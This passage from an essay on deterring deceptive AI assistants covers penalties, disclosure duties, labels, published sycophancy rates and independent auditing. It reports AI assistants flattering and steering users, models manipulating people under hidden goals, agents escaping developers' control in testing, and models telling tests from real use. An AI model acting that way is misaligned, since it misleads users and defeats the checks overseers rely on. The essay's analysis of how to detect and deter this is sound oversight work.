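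If the penalty is $200 million in both cases, the company does better to test and remove the slant. There is still a good argument for punishing deliberate deception more severely, because people who know they are breaking the law try harder to hide it. Volkswagen's employees deleted files and improved the defeat device after engineers raised concerns. But it is difficult to punish concealment without making it profitable for companies to remain ignorant.

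A court could do this by treating a large provider as if it knew what a standard test would have revealed. Public tests for sycophancy already exist, so a provider would have little excuse for skipping them. Similarly, under the EU's new product liability law, manufacturers can generally defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, but not by showing that they didn't look for it. Treating providers as if they had run a test works less well for unfamiliar forms of deception that have no standard test, and for small shops that lack the expertise to run one.

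Test results and incident reports can also become evidence against the company that produced them, so a company that kept poorer records would have less to admit. According to Xinhua, California says in its complaint that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The eight states also cite OpenAI's admissions about the attack on Hugging Face.

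Courts could reduce this disadvantage by lowering penalties for companies that test for deception, promptly fix what they find and compensate the affected users. In the example, a company has a strong reason to correct a slant if it expects a $20 million penalty after correcting it and a $200 million penalty after ignoring it. The lower penalty should depend on fixing the problem, because otherwise a company could run the test, ignore the result and keep the $10 million.

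## How disclosure and outside testing change the calculation

Penalties deter a company only if somebody discovers the deception. Disclosure could reduce the need for investigation, because a company with an honest assistant has a reason to prove it, and buyers can suspect deception when a company offers no proof.

### Why silence should give a bad firm away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that under ideal conditions sellers reveal their quality even if no law requires it. Suppose five companies offer assistants that are worth $100, $80, $60, $40 and $20 a year to a user, depending on how much they slant their answers. If no company discloses anything, users pay the average, which is $60. The company with the best assistant can do better by proving its quality and charging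 $100. The other four assistants are then worth $50 on average, so the next company proves that its assistant is worth $80. That lowers the average of the rest to $40, and the $60 company reveals its quality too. Eventually only the worst company stays silent, and users infer that its assistant is worth $20. Economists call this process unravelling.

The process can stop early if proof is expensive. Suppose it costs $25 per user. The two best companies keep $75 and $55 after paying for it, which is still more than they would get by staying silent. The third would keep only $35, so it stays silent alongside the two worst and charges $40. Users then pay $40 for an assistant that may be worth $20.

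For AI assistants, cost is probably a smaller obstacle to disclosure than the limits of testing and users' lack of suspicion. A company can prove that its assistant passed a particular test, but not that it never misleads anyone, and the proof no longer applies once the company updates the model. For disclosure to work, users also have to notice when a figure is missing and assume the worst, which people who suspect nothing won't do.

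Unravelling may never begin with flattery, because it requires users to pay more for the better product. If they prefer a flattering assistant, the company that flatters least gains nothing by proving it. xAI published figures showing that Grok 4.1 was more sycophantic than its predecessor, although the theory predicts that a company would hide such a result for as long as it could. Perhaps xAI didn't expect many customers to leave over it.

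### What people do with accurate labels

Even a truthful label helps only if people use it well. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, had 330 people each make 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, they could rely on themselves or choose one of ten simulated AI systems.

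A good system was right 90% of the time and a bad one 15%. Each correct answer earned 30 coins, so a good system earned an average of 27 coins per decision and a bad one 4.5. The researchers expected people deciding on their own to be right about 55% of the time, which would earn them an average of 16.5 coins.

Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy label that exposed two thirds of the bad systems, while the remaining third looked as accurate as the good ones. With six bad systems, choosing at random earns 13.5 coins on average, which is worse than deciding alone. Choosing at random among the systems labeled accurate earns 19.5.

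The labels didn't make people use AI more often, but did help them avoid bad systems. Participants got about 1.2 more answers right in every ten when three systems were bad, and 0.8 more when six were. The gain with six bad systems almost entirely offset the effect of doubling their number from three. With nine bad systems, the improvement was small and not statistically significant.

Another 30 participants faced nine bad systems but received enough information to identify the good one with certainty. They got about three more answers right in every ten than people who saw only names. But they handed over only 57.7% of their decisions to a system that was right 90% of the time, and earned almost a fifth less than they could have. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control or distrust of AI may explain this.

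The experiment's results are encouraging for simple, incomplete labels, but it tested accuracy rather than honesty. Participants learned after every decision whether the answer had been right, and none of them had a reason to like a bad system. Neither is usually true when people ask for personal advice. Prices were also fixed, so the study can't show whether labels would make good systems more profitable to sell.

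### Four duties that are easy to confuse

A law could require a company to disclose several different things about its assistant, and they affect the company's calculation in different ways.

| What the company discloses | Example | Main effect on the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| The user is talking to an AI | A notice at the start of the chat | Almost none |
| Somebody pays for a recommendation | "Sponsored" beside a hotel | Lowers the gain, B, but also the expected penalties |
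| How often the assistant flatters or steers | A sycophancy rate from a standard test | Raises q, the chance that users find out |
| What the company optimises for | A list of the rewards used in training | Raises p, the chance of a sanction, if the list is false |

### Telling users that they are talking to an AI

The EU's AI Act has required this notice since 2 August 2026, unless it is obvious that the user is dealing with a machine. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a recent amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 but left the substance of the transparency duties alone. Some businesses mistakenly thought it had delayed the whole law. Among the transparency duties, only the machine-readable marking of AI-generated content received an extension. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European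 Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, so that extension has now run out.

A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin to Me*. But a company can tell users that they are dealing with an AI, as the rules require, and still steer what they buy. People who use ChatGPT already know that it is an AI, and in the experiments on quarrels, flattery swayed people just as much when they believed an AI had written it.

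The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) go slightly further. They aren't binding, but they call for repeated reminders where users are more likely to be misled, such as in financial advice and complaints handling. They also call for AI agents to disclose whom they are acting for. An agent that negotiates for a hotel would have to name the hotel. A booking site's own assistant would presumably name the site, but the traveller still wouldn't learn which hotels pay the site a commission.

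Other EU laws address that problem more directly. One bans misleading omissions, and another, the Digital Services Act, requires online platforms to explain the main factors they use to rank recommendations. The European Commission treats these duties as separate from the AI notice, so a site can't meet them by telling users that its assistant is an AI.

### Labelling sponsorship

A sponsorship label gives users a reason to discount the advice, but it can also change the advice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar more closely suggested a figure. On average, they suggested about $16.50 when they earned more for accurate estimates, about $20 when they earned more for high estimates and nobody disclosed this, and about $24 when the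 estimators knew about the conflict.

The estimators discounted the advice, but not enough, and they did worse than those who hadn't been told. The researchers give two explanations. Advisers may feel free to exaggerate once they have warned the other person, and they may exaggerate more because they expect the other person to discount what they say. The first explanation depends on a conscience, which software lacks, but the second could apply to a company that trains its assistant to maximise sales. If labelled recommendations sold less, training would favour more forceful ones.

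A label can also make steering safer for the company. Suppose secret steering earns a booking site $10 million, but the expected losses from sanctions and a damaged reputation total $12 million, so the site doesn't steer. In the e-book experiment, labels reduced the extra sponsored choices by about 15%, a drop that was not statistically significant. A similar reduction would lower the site's gain to $8.5 million. But a clear label also weakens any legal claim of deception and leaves journalists with little to expose. If the expected losses fall below $8.5 million, the site has a reason to steer.

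That may be acceptable if travellers understand the label and allow for it, because the site is then advertising openly. The coin experiment gives reason to doubt that they will fully allow for it. A later set of experiments, *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), was more favourable to disclosure. When advisers could choose whether to have a conflict of interest, many avoided one because they would have had to disclose it. A booking site might similarly give up commissions rather than label every answer, especially if a rival could advertise that it had no labels.

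### Publishing measured rates

Publishing how often an assistant flatters or steers users would mainly raise q, the chance that the company is found out. In the original example, flattery earned $10 million, while a 5% chance of losing $80 million in future profit meant an expected loss of only $4 million. If regular published tests raised that chance to 50%, the expected loss would be $40 million, and the company would give up the flattery even without a fine. This assumes that discovery would still cost the company $80 million, but the loss would probably be smaller if users saw the published figure and didn't mind.

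Restaurant hygiene grades are the best-known precedent. In 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a card showing the A, B or C grade from their latest inspection. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose and that customers began to respond to differences in hygiene. Scores improved both in cities that made restaurants display the card and in those that left it voluntary. Unravelling would predict this, since customers knew that every restaurant had a grade and could wonder why one was hiding it.

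Jin and Leslie also reported a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness, but that finding has not held up. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader pointed out that a large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before the grades began. Illness also fell in neighbouring counties, although they hadn't changed their grading. There is therefore much stronger evidence that grades changed restaurants' scores than that they made diners healthier.

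The county's inspectors used one scale for every restaurant, and customers saw the result at the door, but AI companies choose their own scales. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (April 2026) reported on about 38,000 real conversations in which people asked Claude for advice about their personal lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Klem and Peters, who used a broader definition and a set of difficult quarrels, found a rate of 63.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its website. Both figures may be right, but a company that could pick its definition would prefer to publish 9%.

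The Anthropic study also shows why measuring can be worthwhile. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9% where the user did not. Anthropic used these patterns to create training examples. In a stress test on relationship questions, the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6. The company acknowledges that it can't tell how much of the improvement came from those examples, because other things changed between the models.

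Regulators would also have to decide whether to measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics or how much it influences people. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed public policy, finance or health with a model that had a hidden goal, or read cards that favoured one side. The researchers measured changes in participants' beliefs and their willingness to commit money. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well it changed people's minds. A company could therefore halve its published rate of manipulation without halving the effect on users, for example by dropping the tactics that didn't work.

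Results also differed between countries and subjects, so a good score on health questions from Americans might be a poor guide to financial advice in India. A grade card for assistants would need separate scores for the most important uses, but Erlei and colleagues' participants did best with information they could act on easily. One solution is to give the public a simple grade and give regulators and business customers the full results.

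### Reporting what the company optimises for

A sycophancy rate can be measured only once a model exists, so a report on how the company trains and selects its models could give an earlier warning. OpenAI disclosed the new training reward based on users' ratings only after it withdrew HH. If it had announced this change beforehand, outside researchers could have tested HH for flattery on the first day, or asked why OpenAI hadn't tested for it.

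Georgetown Law points out that ten days before the rollout of HH was complete, OpenAI had also removed "mass manipulation" from the risks it assessed before release. OpenAI disclosed that change in a revised safety framework, but the public did not know which reward the company had added.

Few ordinary users would read a list of training rewards, so this duty would barely change B or q directly. It would help by giving regulators a specific statement to check. They could check "we do not reward longer conversations" against the company's training code and internal targets, whereas "We want ChatGPT to be useful" is too vague to be false. A false statement would also give a court clear evidence of what the company knew, which would make a penalty more likely.

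The report would have to include the measures a company uses to choose which version to release, as well as those it uses in training. Even a company that doesn't train on user ratings could end up with a flattering assistant if it repeatedly released whichever version users liked most in A/B tests.

### Who pays the tester

A company that publishes its own results can choose the test, the grader and when to publish. In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, another Claude model judged whether the conversations were sycophantic. Anthropic had staff check a small sample and explained that this protected users' privacy, but outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

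Hiring an outside tester doesn't solve the problem if the tester depends on the company for its next contract. Evidence for this comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) found that these auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In an experiment, other factories were randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. AI providers could pay into a similar fund, with a regulator choosing who tests which assistant.

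Independent researchers already run some tests that companies might not commission. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, tested whether new models would try to persuade people of dangerous views. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never agreed to do so on the most extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. Such persuasion is far more serious than mild deception, but the same method would work for sycophancy or steering. Because the researchers gave rival models the same test, customers could compare the companies, which a company's report on its own models rarely allows.

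### Tests that a model can recognise

Volkswagen's cars passed their emissions tests because their software detected when they were being tested. Language models may learn to do something similar without anyone programming them to. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5, despite its better sycophancy results, seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use, although this awareness had only modest effects on its behaviour so far. OpenAI warned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

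A company can also train for a known test without meaning to cheat. Training on examples like those in a public test will improve the score, but the model may keep flattering people in ways the test doesn't cover. Tests with secret questions that change regularly are harder to game. They are also harder for outsiders to criticise, so a tester could publish its method and old questions while keeping the current ones secret.

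Testers can also make their conversations look more real. In its stress test, Anthropic had the new model continue real chats in which an earlier Claude model had been sycophantic. Users had shared these chats through a feedback button, so they may not have been typical, but they probably looked more real than a standard test question.

### Access to the live product

Klem and Peters compared websites with developer interfaces and showed that a test of the underlying model can miss what happens in the product. Inspectors would therefore have to use the same app or website as customers, at times the company can't predict.

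Inspectors would also need many customer profiles. If an assistant misled only the most gullible 2% of its users, an inspector who drew profiles at random would need about 150 to have a 95% chance of including at least one of those users, and many more to estimate how often the assistant misled them. Automated conversations make this affordable for a regulator.

The company's own records are a better source, because they contain conversations with every kind of user. Satisfaction scores alone won't identify the bad conversations. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* describes an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations, which found rare cases where the AI undermined a user's ability to make decisions. Those users at first rated the conversations positively.

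An auditor could search such records without reading everyone's private chats. The company would run the auditor's search on its own computers and return only totals, and the auditor would check a sample with users' permission. Companies can do this, since Anthropic used a privacy-preserving tool to study a million conversations, but they have little reason to volunteer it. When Georgetown Law reviewed OpenAI's response three months after the HH episode, the company had published only summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.
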